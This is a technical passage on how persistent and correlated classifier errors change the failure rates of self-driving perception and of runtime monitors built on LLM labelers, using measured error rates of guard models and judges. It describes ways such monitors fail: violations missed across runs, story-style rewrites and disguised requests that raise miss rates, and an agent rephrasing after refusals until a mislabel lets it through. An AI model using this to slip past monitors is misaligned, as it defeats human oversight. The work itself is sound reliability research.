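A self-driving car depends on a classifier's labels, much as a monitor does. A neural network labels each camera image, for example as "pedestrian" or "empty", and a controller acts on the label. Engineers can prove that the controller obeys its rules, but the proof assumes the labels are right. Vehicle researchers have therefore developed ways to calculate the whole system's failure rate from its classifier's error rates. Most of these methods assume that errors on successive images are independent. This is often false for video, and assuming it can change the calculated failure rate by several orders of magnitude.

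### From a confusion matrix to a failure rate

Badithela and colleagues build a Markov chain from a confusion matrix and a controller, and use it to show how much the failure rate depends on the controller. Their simulated car drives along a road of 65 cells and should stop at cell 56, just before the sidewalk, only for a pedestrian. At each step the classifier reports "pedestrian", "object" or "empty", and the controller assumes the report is correct. After "empty" the car speeds up by one unit until it reaches its top speed, and after "object" it slows to one cell per step. After "pedestrian" it follows a program that provably stops at the right cell if the readings are correct.

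A car with a top speed of one cell per step can stop within a single step, so only the last reading matters. It stops correctly for a pedestrian 67% of the time. With the same classifier, the car that starts at ten cells per step needs ten suitable readings, so it stops correctly only 9% of the time.

The confusion matrix alone can also be misleading about which error matters more. This classifier mistakes an empty sidewalk for a pedestrian more often (3 times in 15) than it mistakes an object for one (2 times in 15), but at higher top speeds the car wrongly stops more often beside objects. It has already slowed down for the object, so a single false "pedestrian" reading can stop it. Beside an empty sidewalk, the car is moving fast and would need several false readings in a row to stop.

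Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, applied the same approach to an experimental Boeing system that steers an airplane along a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet estimates from a camera image how far the plane is from the centerline and which way its nose points. The plane must stay within 8 meters of the line and must never turn more than 35 degrees away from it. The researchers used 11,108 images to build one confusion matrix for position and one for heading. The heading matrix is:

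| True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight (7,035 images) | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left (2,101 images) | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right (1,972 images) | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

The network identifies the heading correctly in 70% of images. The 10.7% in the last row matters most for safety. If the plane is on the centerline with its nose to the right and the network reports "left", the controller usually steers further right and the plane exceeds the 35-degree limit. Combining the published matrices for heading and position gives a 9.5% chance of exceeding the limit at each step that starts from that position and heading. This calculation treats heading and position errors as independent, as the published model does, although both estimates come from the same image.

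To reduce these errors, Păsăreanu and colleagues added a guard that inspects the network's internal activations and rejects an image if they match a pattern typical of large errors. The guard passes 82.1% of images. On those, the network gets the heading right 76% of the time, and the 9.5% falls to 4.7%. After a rejection the system takes another image, and it aborts after a fixed number of rejections in a row (ten in the published code). If each new image independently has an 82.1% chance of passing, ten rejections in a row happen about three times in 100 million. The researchers take the low abort rate as a sign that the mechanism works well. But rejections may not be independent, since a camera facing the sun will still be facing it a moment later. If the cause of the first rejection always persisted through the next nine, the plane would abort at 17.9% of its readings.

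### Ranges instead of single rates

The entries of a confusion matrix are estimates, and the true rates may be worse. Păsăreanu and colleagues also computed confidence intervals for the final failure probability, but with more than four steps the calculation did not finish within two hours. Using a single value for each rate, the calculation handled 30 steps in less than a tenth of a second.

Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, put the uncertainty into the model itself. They use an interval Markov decision process, in which each probability can lie anywhere within a range, and software computes the lowest and highest probability that the rule holds. In their example, a car has to brake for an obstacle. They build the ranges in three steps:

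1. Divide the distance to the obstacle into bins and count how often the detector recognizes the obstacle in each.
2. Replace each rate with a confidence interval. For 95% confidence that all intervals are right at once, 40 bins would need 99.875% confidence each. This is the same sum bound that limits the chance of a wrong verdict.
3. Widen each interval by an estimate of how much the detection rate changes between the near and far ends of the bin.

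Narrow bins contain few images, which makes the confidence intervals wide. Wide bins contain more images but need more widening in step 3.

In a test of the method in the driving simulator CARLA, a car approached a stationary Toyota Prius at 20 meters per second from 50 meters away. The car used an existing object detector, YOLO11, and crashed in 330 of 500 runs. The method's range contained the true safety probability at every bin width, while the range from an older method, which uses the measured rates without adjustment, never did. Without step 3, the new method was reliable only at small bin widths.

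These ranges describe the conditions under which the researchers collected the images. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, add a test for a new environment. They first build an interval model from the original data and compute a lower limit, 1 − β, on the probability that the system obeys the rule (β is their symbol, not the miss rate). They then collect data in the new environment and estimate the probability, 1 − γ, that the true error rates there lie within the model's ranges. This gives a nested guarantee that, with confidence 1 − γ, the system obeys the rule with probability at least 1 − β. If the new environment differs a lot, the confidence falls, and the engineer can see by how much. A company could use the same test before moving a labeler from English-speaking to Spanish-speaking customers.

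### Do errors on successive frames cancel out?

All of these models draw a new error at every step. Păsăreanu and colleagues say they assume independently drawn images, but they list lighting and weather among the reasons the same position can produce different images, and neither changes much from one frame to the next. The model that Peper and colleagues use also draws a new random environment at each step. Cleaveland and colleagues let the chance of detection depend on the distance to the obstacle but not on whether the detector saw it a moment earlier.

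The CARLA test gives some reassurance, because it used a real detector and its ranges would have had to hold despite any persistence in the errors. But it involved only one obstacle, and its confidence intervals are probably too narrow. The 181,000 images came from 500 drives, which gives roughly 4,300 images per five-meter bin. Each drive contributed about nine images to a bin, all showing the same car from nearly the same place. With 4,300 independent images, a detection rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points at 95% confidence. If all nine images from a drive always agreed, the margin would be 4.4 points.

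Persistence could make the pedestrian results better or worse. If the classifier gave the same reading throughout the approach, the fast car would stop correctly 67% of the time instead of 9%, because a correct first reading would hold for all ten. But a slow car speeds up dangerously only after several false "empty" readings. The probability of three in a row is 0.8% if errors are independent, but up to 20% if one false reading always leads to the next.

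Whether errors persist depends on what causes them. *The missing link* (2021) is a template for arguing that a perception system is safe enough, and it requires engineers to state how errors on single frames add up to a dangerous sequence. In one example, a car waiting to turn left has to estimate the speed of an oncoming vehicle. If rain makes the system misplace the oncoming vehicle, the template treats the errors on successive frames as independent. If the vehicle's reflective surface is the cause, the same error will return in every frame. The template therefore uses a separate error rate and formula for each condition and weights the results by how often each condition occurs.

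Neural-network detectors often flicker, losing an object from one frame to the next even when little has moved, according to *Failing to Learn* (2017). The paper's method finds these errors by following the object with a separate tracker and flagging frames where the detector misses it. This works for short misses, but if the detector never detected the object, the tracker has nothing to follow.

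### A model with memory

*Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) models misses with a two-state Markov chain, whose states are "detected" and "missed". Two numbers determine the chain: β, the long-run share of time the object is missed, and L, the average length of a run of misses in steps. At each step, a run of misses ends with probability 1/L. For the long-run share to stay at β, runs must begin as often as they end, so a detected object becomes a missed one with probability β / (L(1 − β)). With β = 10% and L = 10, those probabilities are 10% and 1.1%. Errors are independent when L = 1/(1 − β), which is 1.1 steps when β = 10%.

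The researchers put this model between a driving simulator and Apollo, an open-source driving program, and had the car follow another vehicle to a red light. They varied the share of misses from 0 to 100% and the average run length up to ten seconds. The share of simulations without a collision rose with the detection rate up to about 75% and then leveled off. The length of the longest gap in detection mattered much more than the detection rate. Even with a low detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if the gaps were short enough.

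In a second experiment, a pedestrian crossed the road. The system detected the pedestrian in every frame but sometimes lost track and treated the person as a new object. As the chance of this approached 50% per frame, Apollo could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed and did not brake. The researchers compare this to the 2018 crash in which an experimental self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Frequent short interruptions were dangerous here because Apollo needed an unbroken history to predict the pedestrian's path, whereas they were harmless when the obstacle was always ahead of the car.

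The transition probabilities in these experiments were invented. In *PEM* (2023), Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues estimated such probabilities from nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 recorded driving scenes of 20 seconds each. They ran Apollo's perception software on the recordings and compared its output with the human annotations. They counted how often a detected object stayed detected and how often a missed one stayed missed, separately for each zone around the car and for four levels of visibility. The annotations are half a second apart, so the counts can't show changes in detection between them.

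They ran three traffic scenarios 500 times for each of three sensor setups. With a camera alone, the car came within a meter of the obstacle in 99.2% of runs with a pedestrian crossing, 61.6% with a slower vehicle ahead and 59.0% with both. It never came that close with LiDAR (a laser scanner), alone or combined with the other sensors. In the pedestrian scenario, the camera's detection rate was similar to that of the other setups, but large errors in the estimated position caused the failures. A model without position errors would therefore not have revealed the problem, even with a realistic share of misses and realistic run lengths. The paper's model leaves out false detections, which would be needed to estimate a monitor's false alarms.

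### What lasting errors do to a verdict

The two-state model works for any labeler. Suppose an agent discusses another customer's account for five turns in a row, and the labeler misses 10% of such turns. If the misses are independent, it misses all five with probability 0.1^5, or 0.001%. If they last ten turns on average, the probability is

β(1 − 1/L)^4 = 10% × 0.9^4 = 6.6%.

If a violation lasts five turns, the labeler misses the first with probability 10%, and after each miss, it misses the next turn with probability 90%. The overall miss rate is the same as with independent misses, but the monitor is about 6,500 times as likely to overlook the violation.

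Persistence has the opposite effect on false alarms. Under the rule that *p* never happens, independent errors at α = 1% cause a false alarm in 39.5% of harmless 50-step traces. With errors that last L steps on average, the rate is

1 − (1 − α)(1 − α/(L(1 − α)))^49,

which is 5.8% for L = 10. In 1,000 harmless traces, the labeler produces about 500 spurious labels either way. Independent errors are spread over 395 traces, whereas persistent ones are concentrated in 58, with almost nine in each.

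| Average run of errors | Five-step violation missed (β = 10%) | False alarm in 50 harmless steps (α = 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0.001% | 39.5% |
| 2 steps | 0.6% | 22.8% |
| 5 steps | 4.1% | 10.3% |
| 10 steps | 6.6% | 5.8% |
| 20 steps | 8.1% | 3.4% |

(The middle column ignores spurious labels elsewhere in the trace, which could raise an alarm for the wrong reason.)

An engineer who assumes independence will therefore overestimate false alarms under this rule and underestimate missed violations that last several steps. The underestimate is more serious, partly because it is harder to notice. Staff who review alarms will soon see fewer false ones than expected, but their reviews don't cover violations that raised no alarm.

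For a violation that takes only one step, such as a refund, the classifier has a 10% chance of missing the label, however long its errors last. But a spurious *verified* label earlier on can also hide an unverified refund, and the chance of this does depend on persistence. If the refund comes at turn 40, the chance of a spurious *verified* in the previous 39 turns is 32% with independent errors and 4.7% with errors that last ten turns on average.

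### Waiting for several detections in a row

One defense against a noisy labeler is to raise an alarm only after several reports in a row. How well this works depends almost entirely on how long the errors last. The next table uses the same error rates to compare alarms raised after one report with those raised after three in a row.

| | Independent errors | Errors lasting 10 steps on average |
|---|---|---|
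| One report: false alarm in 50 harmless steps | 39.5% | 5.8% |
| One report: five-step violation missed | 0.001% | 6.6% |
| Three in a row: false alarm in 50 harmless steps | 0.005% | 4.6% |
| Three in a row: five-step violation missed | 12.5% | 10.0% |

With independent errors, waiting for three reports almost eliminates false alarms, but the monitor misses one violation in eight. With persistent errors, waiting removes only about a fifth of the false alarms, because a spurious run usually lasts at least three steps once it starts. The monitor also misses more violations than before. A company that chose the three-report window from a calculation that assumed independent errors would expect one false alarm in about 20,000 harmless traces but get one in 22.

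The same applies when the rule requires a proposition to hold at several consecutive steps. For Ruchkin and colleagues' underwater vehicle, which must keep its pipeline in view for eleven readings, independent misses gave a false-alarm rate of 68.6%. If runs of misses average ten readings, the rate drops to 19.5%, because detections and misses both come in long runs. A window in the rule would not help much against these false alarms, because most of the gaps would be longer than the window.

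Checking again several steps later works better than checking again at the next step. With α = 1% and L = 10, a labeler that is wrong now has a 90% chance of being wrong at the next step, 35% ten steps later and 13% twenty steps later. Waiting helps with facts that stay true for a long time, such as whether a customer has been verified, but a five-step violation would be over before the second check. A check that uses different evidence, such as the identity database's log, can happen immediately. A second language model is a weaker check if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first.

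### Measuring how long errors last

A confusion matrix doesn't show how long runs of errors last. Engineers often build the matrix from images or conversation turns drawn at random, which loses the order of the errors. To estimate the average run length L, someone has to check consecutive steps by hand and count how often one error follows another. Piazzoni and colleagues made this count with the driving data. For example, if 180 out of 200 missed steps are followed by another miss, a run continues with probability 90% and L is 10. Steps at the end of a trace have no successor, so they don't belong in the count.

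These probabilities fit into the calculation that follows two copies of the monitor, one reading the true labels and the other the reported labels. Each pair of monitor states must also include whether the labeler is currently making an error, because the chance of an error at the next step depends on it. This adds one yes-or-no state per proposition, so two propositions multiply the number of combinations by four.

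The two-state model gives every run of errors the same chance of ending at each step, so it doesn't fit a labeler whose errors sometimes never end. Suppose the labeler misses every disclosure in 5% of conversations, because of the language or an unusual way of writing addresses, and misses each disclosure independently with probability 5.3% in the rest. The overall miss rate is again 10%, and the labeler misses all five steps of a violation with probability 5.0%. Checking again twenty turns later would not help in the 5% of conversations where the labeler always fails. The approach of *The missing link* is more informative for such a labeler. The company measures error rates separately for each language or type of customer, then averages over these groups.

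### Counting frames or counting errors

Run length also matters when engineers convert error rates into a measure regulators can use. *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) estimates the mean time between failures of a self-driving car, where a failure is a collision with severe or fatal injuries. It multiplies the rate of serious perception errors by the probability that the car is in a situation where such an error would cause a collision. The sum of these products over different speeds and road types is the collision rate, and its inverse is the mean time between failures.

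The paper calculates a figure of about 130,000 hours for human drivers on German highways. Drone recordings of highway traffic show that a car is in a potentially dangerous position behind another about 20% of the time. (The paper also gives this figure as 17.6%, but its table adds up to 19.9%.) To match human drivers, the perception system could therefore make at most one serious error in roughly 26,000 hours.

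For comparison, the researchers tested a LiDAR-based detector on 1.4 hours of recordings and found three serious misses, lasting 17 frames in total. Counting each frame as a separate error gives 12.1 errors per hour (the paper prints "per second") and a mean time between failures of about 0.4 hours. Counting each miss as one error gives about 2.3 hours, so the choice of unit alone changes the result by a factor of almost six. The detector is an academic one and far from the target in either case, and three events are too few for a reliable estimate.

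A miss that lasts longer has more time to coincide with a dangerous situation, so it should count for more than a short one, though not in proportion to its number of frames. Neither the number of misses nor the number of missed frames is therefore quite the right measure. Oboril and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats one miss of 500 frames the same as 100 misses of five frames, and they planned to include duration in later work.

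A report on a text monitor can have the same ambiguity. "The labeler makes one error per 100 turns" could mean isolated errors in many conversations or long runs of errors in a few, and these patterns produce very different numbers of false alarms. A company that buys a labeler should ask for the share of conversations with at least one error as well as the share of turns with errors.

The multiplication in this model also assumes that perception errors are no more common in dangerous situations than in harmless ones. For a monitor, the equivalent assumption is that the labeler works as well on conversations that break the rule as on those that obey it. This is doubtful if the customers who push for an improper refund are also the ones who write confusingly.

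### A car acts on its errors

These studies calculate the probability that a vehicle does something unsafe, not the probability that a monitor gives a wrong verdict. A vehicle acts on its labels, and its actions change what it sees next. When Badithela and colleagues' car wrongly reads "empty", it speeds up and has fewer chances to correct the mistake before it reaches the sidewalk. When TaxiNet estimates the heading wrongly, the plane turns and the next image shows the taxiway from a different angle. A passive monitor doesn't affect the conversations it checks, so the company can record them once and run any number of labelers and monitors on them. A recorded drive is less useful for testing a new detector, because the car might have driven differently with it.

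Vehicles can also recover from short errors, which many monitors can't do. A car that misses the vehicle ahead for two frames can still brake at the third. Oboril and colleagues found that, in their highway traffic, a false detection could cause a serious rear-end collision only if it lasted more than a second and made the car brake hard throughout. If a monitor's verdict is permanent, a single spurious label is enough to make it wrong. So the finding that many short gaps are safer than a few long ones applies to detecting a lasting violation, but for false alarms under a "never" rule, many short errors are worse than a few long ones.

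The difference largely disappears once the monitor starts to block actions. Suppose the agent has verified the customer but the labeler missed it, so the monitor blocks a proper refund. The agent then repeats the check, asking again for the name and zip code. If the two errors are independent, the labeler misses both checks with probability 1%, and the customer usually loses only a minute. If it missed the first check because it doesn't recognize how this agent confirms an identity, it will probably miss the second too, and the chance of two misses could be close to 10%.

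Blocking can also give an agent that hasn't verified the customer more chances to get through. The agent may rephrase its request after each refusal, and the labeler may mistakenly report *verified* on any new turn. If α = 1% and errors are independent, five extra turns add a 4.9% chance of at least one such mistake. The recorded conversations don't show how the system would behave with blocking, because the agent never had to respond to a refusal in them. To estimate how often a blocking monitor fails, the company has to run the agent, labeler and monitor together, or include the agent's reactions in the Markov chain, as Badithela and colleagues did with their car's controller.

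## How reliable language models are as labelers

The calculations so far assumed a labeler with α = 1% and β = 10%. Most studies that could supply measured rates are about safety. They test guard models, which are classifiers trained to flag unsafe requests and replies, and judges, which are general-purpose language models that grade text according to a prompt. Both act as labelers for the proposition "unsafe", so flagging a safe text is a spurious label and passing an unsafe one is a missed label. "The agent verified the customer" is a more factual claim than "this reply is unsafe", so a labeler may do better on it than these studies suggest.

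### Error rates against human labels

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four open safety classifiers from 2024 on 100 replies, half of which a majority of three people had labeled unsafe. WildGuard was the most accurate, matching the human majority on 93% of replies. It missed 2% of the unsafe replies and flagged 12% of the safe ones, while ShieldGemma missed 50% and flagged 10%. WildGuard's 2% is only one of 50 unsafe replies, so its true miss rate could be as high as about 11%.

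An overall agreement rate can hide a strong bias toward one type of error. In *SARSteer* (2025), a judge agreed with human annotators on 90.8% of 500 replies, but it flagged 43 of the 314 safe replies as unsafe (13.7%) and missed only 3 of the 186 unsafe ones (1.6%). The judge often reacted to a dangerous topic even when the reply was harmless. A labeler with the same bias would report *refund* when a conversation only mentioned refunds.

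Published error rates sometimes have the wrong denominator. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports a false negative rate of 9.6% for its judge and says the judge misses one violation in ten. But the 9.6% is 26 missed violations divided by all 270 replies in the sample. The reported precision of 94.4% implies that about 195 of those replies were violations, so the judge missed about 13% of them. The judge's false positive rate is also about 13%, not the reported 3.7%.

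Accuracy also depends on how many of the test cases are unsafe. The classifier in *Jev-Guard* (2026) was right on 85.2% of test cases about harmful content, although it flagged more than half of the safe ones. Its accuracy was still high because about three quarters of the cases were unsafe. If only 1% had been unsafe, the same error rates would have given an accuracy of 46%. On cybersecurity cases, the classifier instead missed a fifth of the unsafe ones.

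| Labeler | Accuracy | Safe text flagged (spurious) | Unsafe text passed (missed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier (Eiras and colleagues) | 83% | 22% | 12% |
| ShieldGemma (Eiras and colleagues) | 70% | 10% | 50% |
| Llama Guard 3 (Eiras and colleagues) | 92% | 12% | 4% |
| WildGuard (Eiras and colleagues) | 93% | 12% | 2% |
| Judge in *SARSteer* | 90.8% | 13.7% | 1.6% |
| Judge in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | 86.7% | 13% | 13% |
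| *Jev-Guard*, harmful content | 85.2% | 54.3% | 1.8% |
| *Jev-Guard*, cybersecurity | 93.8% | 3.2% | 21.2% |

The balance between missed violations and false alarms depends on the model and its prompt. *UDHRBench* (2026) had several language models judge whether replies respect human rights. Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they flagged compliant replies. For Fanar the ratio was 14 to 1 with one prompt and 20 to 1 with another, and it fell to about 5 to 1 when the prompt included worked examples. Another model in the test erred mostly by flagging compliant replies.

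A labeler can also be accurate on one label and miss most cases of another. *Explicit State Elicitation Is Not Enough* (2026) tested language models on four labels for handling a stored memory: use it, ignore it, update it or ask the user. With the basic prompt, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B missed fewer than 1% of the "use" cases and none of the "update" cases, but 91% of the "ignore" cases and 89% of the "ask" cases. About three in five of its "update" labels were wrong. A company therefore needs to measure α and β for each proposition, with the prompt it will use.

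Error rates vary most with the text being labeled. Llama Guard 3 flagged 12% of the safe replies in Eiras and colleagues' test, which is built around requests for harmful content. In the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), the same model flagged an average of 0.07% of replies in five harmless datasets. A rate of 12% per turn would put a spurious label in 99.8% of harmless 50-turn conversations, compared with 3.4% at a rate of 0.07%.

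Newer guards still flag a lot of harmless text when the test is hard. In *Exstill* (2026), a vendor's comparison, three public guard models flagged 17.8% to 29.2% of the harmless items, and the vendor's own model flagged 9.8%. For the refund rule, the hard cases are turns where the agent asks for a name without checking it, explains the refund policy or refuses a refund. A sample of ordinary turns may contain few of these, in which case the α measured on it will be too low for conversations that contain many.

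### When people disagree

All these rates treat human labels as the truth, but people also disagree with each other. In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two annotators chose whether to allow a text, warn about it, send it for review or refuse it. They agreed on 85.5% of 27,819 labels. Where they agreed, a language model's assessment differed from theirs 3.9% of the time. Cases on which two people agree tend to be the easy ones, so this doesn't show that the model is more reliable than the people.

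Researchers often report agreement as Cohen's κ, which corrects for the agreement that two labelers would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa (κ) is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In *SARSteer*, the judge and the annotators agreed on 90.8% of replies. Given how often each used the two labels, they would have agreed on 51.2% by chance, so κ is 0.81. Two human experts reached 0.69 in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators reached only 0.55 on borderline prompts, which the researchers had picked from a strong guard model's mistakes. Language models also disagree with each other. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), pairs of models gave conflicting labels to between 10% and 20% of the items in a safety dataset.

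Language model judges can now agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. *LUDIUS* (2026) used a judge to score how robots behave toward the people they live with. The judge agreed with the majority of three annotators on about 90% of the scoring items, with a κ of about 0.8, similar to the agreement among the annotators. Once a judge reaches this level, comparing it with annotators can hardly show further improvement, because a disagreement may be the annotators' error.

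Wrong reference labels distort β much more than α when the event is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 turns contain a verification, and an annotator wrongly marks 1% of the other turns, adding about ten. A perfect labeler would then appear to miss about 10 of 30 verifications, for a measured β of about 33%. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry after re-examining 1,420 apparent errors by its guard model. It attributes 77% of the apparent misses to wrong benchmark labels, but only 3% of the apparent spurious labels. The model's developers had an interest in blaming the benchmark, so an outside check would be more convincing.

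Some of this disagreement is avoidable for a monitor. Two people may differ on whether "great, that matches" counts as a verification if the agent never looked up the account. The company can settle this by writing down what *verified* means before anyone labels a turn, which it has to decide anyway because the formula doesn't define the word.

### Asking the same question again

A language model may label the same text differently on a second run. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge whether agents that had left part of a review undone admitted it. The researchers ran the judge eight times on each of 774 cases. All eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of cases, and a single verdict matched the majority of the eight 97.7% of the time. Most disagreements were over whether the agent had claimed to have checked everything or had only failed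 to mention the gap.

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found more variation with an older judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which compared 50 pairs of answers ten times each. The judge ran at temperature zero, which is supposed to remove the randomness from its choice of words. It still changed its verdict on ten of the pairs, and for those pairs, two runs disagreed about a third of the time. Across 29 tasks, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that it took 11 runs on average for the majority verdict to have a 95% chance of matching the majority verdict from 50 runs.

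A monitor that uses such a labeler can give different verdicts on the same recorded conversation. To reproduce a verdict, an auditor needs the labels from the original run. TRAC stores these labels whenever they change the formula.

Repeated runs remove random errors but not systematic ones. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four tasks, including fact checking and code review. When one model answered the same question several times, it made nearly the same mistakes each time, and a majority of three answers was hardly better than a single answer.

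A monitor depends on the labeler being right at every step that matters, so consistency is a more relevant measure than average accuracy on single answers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tests 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right every time, across repeated runs and all the variants in a group. For the weakest model, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time was 80 percentage points.

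These figures are only a rough guide to how often text labelers err. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much more on text than on images. The questions also came from ones that at least one model had already failed, so the error rates are higher than they would be on a random sample of easy questions.

### Order, length and style

Judges often compare two answers, and the order can affect the verdict. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how often swapping the answers changed the verdict on two sets of comparisons. On one of them, JudgeBench, swapping changed 38% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, 10.5% of GPT-5.4's, and about 2% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's and Claude Opus 4.6's. Qwen 3 8B was among the most consistent judges when the order stayed the same, yet it changed 37% of its verdicts after a swap.

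A labeler that answers yes or no about one turn does not compare two answers, but its prompt may list several propositions, and a company can check whether reordering them changes the labels. Length is another known influence. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which judges favored longer answers, a bias that some human annotators share.

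A reply's style affects yes-or-no labels. Eiras and colleagues had a language model rewrite their 100 replies as bullet points, as news reports and as stories. People who labeled the new versions agreed with the original labels at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting had left the meaning almost intact. Bullet points made little difference to the classifiers, but the story versions raised the HarmBench classifier's miss rate from 12% to 36%, ShieldGemma's from 50% to 70% and WildGuard's from 2% to 12%. Llama Guard 3 missed slightly fewer unsafe replies when they were written as stories, but it flagged 18% of the safe ones, up from 12%.

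WildGuard's overall accuracy fell only from 93% to 91%, because the guard also flagged fewer safe stories. A company that tracked only accuracy would have overlooked a sixfold increase in missed labels. It could cause such an increase just by giving its agent a chattier tone.

### Stated confidence

Many labelers give a probability with each label. If the labeler is calibrated, labels given a probability of 70% are correct 70% of the time, and an engineer can use the probabilities to choose a threshold. According to *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025), language models used as judges are usually overconfident.

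*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared two ways of getting a probability from a judge, using 490 pairs of answers. The first method asked the judge for the probability that answer A was better. Its average error was 12 percentage points, and among pairs where the stated probability averaged 69%, A was better in only 46% of cases. The second method read the probabilities that the model assigned to the possible next words of its verdict. Its average error was 27 points, and where it gave A a 3% chance, A was better 31% of the time.

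Labelers can also be underconfident. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) tested a classifier that estimates the probability that a source supports a claim. Among claims it gave about a 5% chance of being supported, 29% were supported. If a similar labeler estimated whether each turn contains a verification, an engineer who discarded every turn it scored at 5% would expect to lose one verification per 20 discarded turns but would lose almost six.

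Sometimes no confidence threshold helps separate a judge's correct verdicts from its wrong ones. Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) report in *VERDI* that when a judge has to answer in a structured format, its word probabilities rise above 0.999 for nearly every verdict, right or wrong. They measured how well confidence separates the two with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5. Three Qwen3.5 models scored between 0.32 and 0.49, so they tended to be more confident when they were wrong.

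Qi and colleagues instead estimate confidence from the judge's written reasoning, for example by checking whether its intermediate findings fit its final verdict. This raised the score to between 0.56 and 0.70 for the Qwen models, and GPT-4.1-mini scored between 0.72 and 0.91. The method needs a judge that writes out its reasoning. Some commercial guards give no confidence score, and *Poly-Guard* (2025) found no clear evidence that the word probabilities of open guard models are calibrated. An engineer who wants α = 0.1% for *verified* therefore has to set the threshold using hand-checked turns, even if the labeler reports its confidence.

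### New topics, languages and formats

A labeler tested in one language may do much worse in another. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives results by language as F1 scores, which are high only if the guard finds most unsafe prompts and raises few false alarms. The guard has a third label, "controversial", between safe and unsafe. The 4-billion-parameter version scores between 74 and 92 out of 100, depending on the language, when controversial prompts count as unsafe, and between 41 and 75 when they count as safe. A company's choice of how to treat controversial prompts can therefore affect the score more than the language does.

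Good results on public test sets are weak evidence of how well a model will label new text, because it may have seen the test examples in training. One detector in *GuardNet* (2026) had a perfect F1 score on a set that overlapped with public data and a score of zero on examples it had not seen. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that one leading guard was 57 percentage points less accurate on newly written prompts than on published ones. A labeler can also do worse when the monitored system is replaced. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges validated on one model's replies did worse on another's.

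A labeler's error rate can also be higher on text written to mislead it than the rate measured on ordinary text. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that six guards' rates of disagreement with the reference labels were mostly below 8% on replies to plain Chinese requests, but 14% to 24% on replies to disguised ones.

### What a vote can and cannot remove

An obvious remedy is to ask several models and take the majority. Suppose an odd number k of judges label a turn, each is wrong with probability r, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong if more than half of them are, which has probability

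B(k, r) = Σ C(k, i) r^i (1 − r)^(k−i), summed over i from (k + 1)/2 to k,

where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i judges out of k. For three judges this is 3r²(1 − r) + r³, or 2.8% at r = 10%.

Now suppose that a share c of turns misleads every judge, for instance because the agent confirms identities in an unusual way, and that errors on the remaining turns are independent with probability r. The majority is then wrong with probability

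c + (1 − c) B(k, r).

Adding judges shrinks the second term but leaves c unchanged. The table compares two cases, one with independent errors and one with c = 6% and r = 4.26%. A single judge is wrong 10% of the time in both.

| Judges | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, 6% shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 6.5% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 6.1% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 6.0% |

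The correlation between the two judges' errors is 0.57 in the last column. It would be 0 if the errors were independent and 1 if both judges always failed on the same turns.

### How strongly models share errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the wrong answers. Models from the same company made more similar errors, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

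Two accurate models often agree simply because both are usually right. Two independent models with 90% accuracy would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. Goel and colleagues therefore measure only the similarity beyond this level, with a correction like that in Cohen's κ. They also count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and use the models' probabilities. By this measure, similarity still rose with accuracy across 130 models.

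When two judges both mislabel a yes-or-no item, they give the same answer, so it matters how often they err on the same items. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured this for judges picking the better of two replies. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. With an average error rate of 8%, a vote among three independent judges would be wrong 1.8% of the time, but the actual vote was wrong 6.7% of the time. On a second set, about safety, the vote was right 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the average judge.

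Wrong reference labels could account for part of this correlation. If the reference is wrong and all three judges are right, the test counts this as a shared error. Judges with independent errors on 5% of cases would show a correlation of 0.33 if 3% of the reference labels were wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that wrong labels had only a small effect for a group of weaker open models, but those models made many more errors, so a few wrong labels had less effect on the result.

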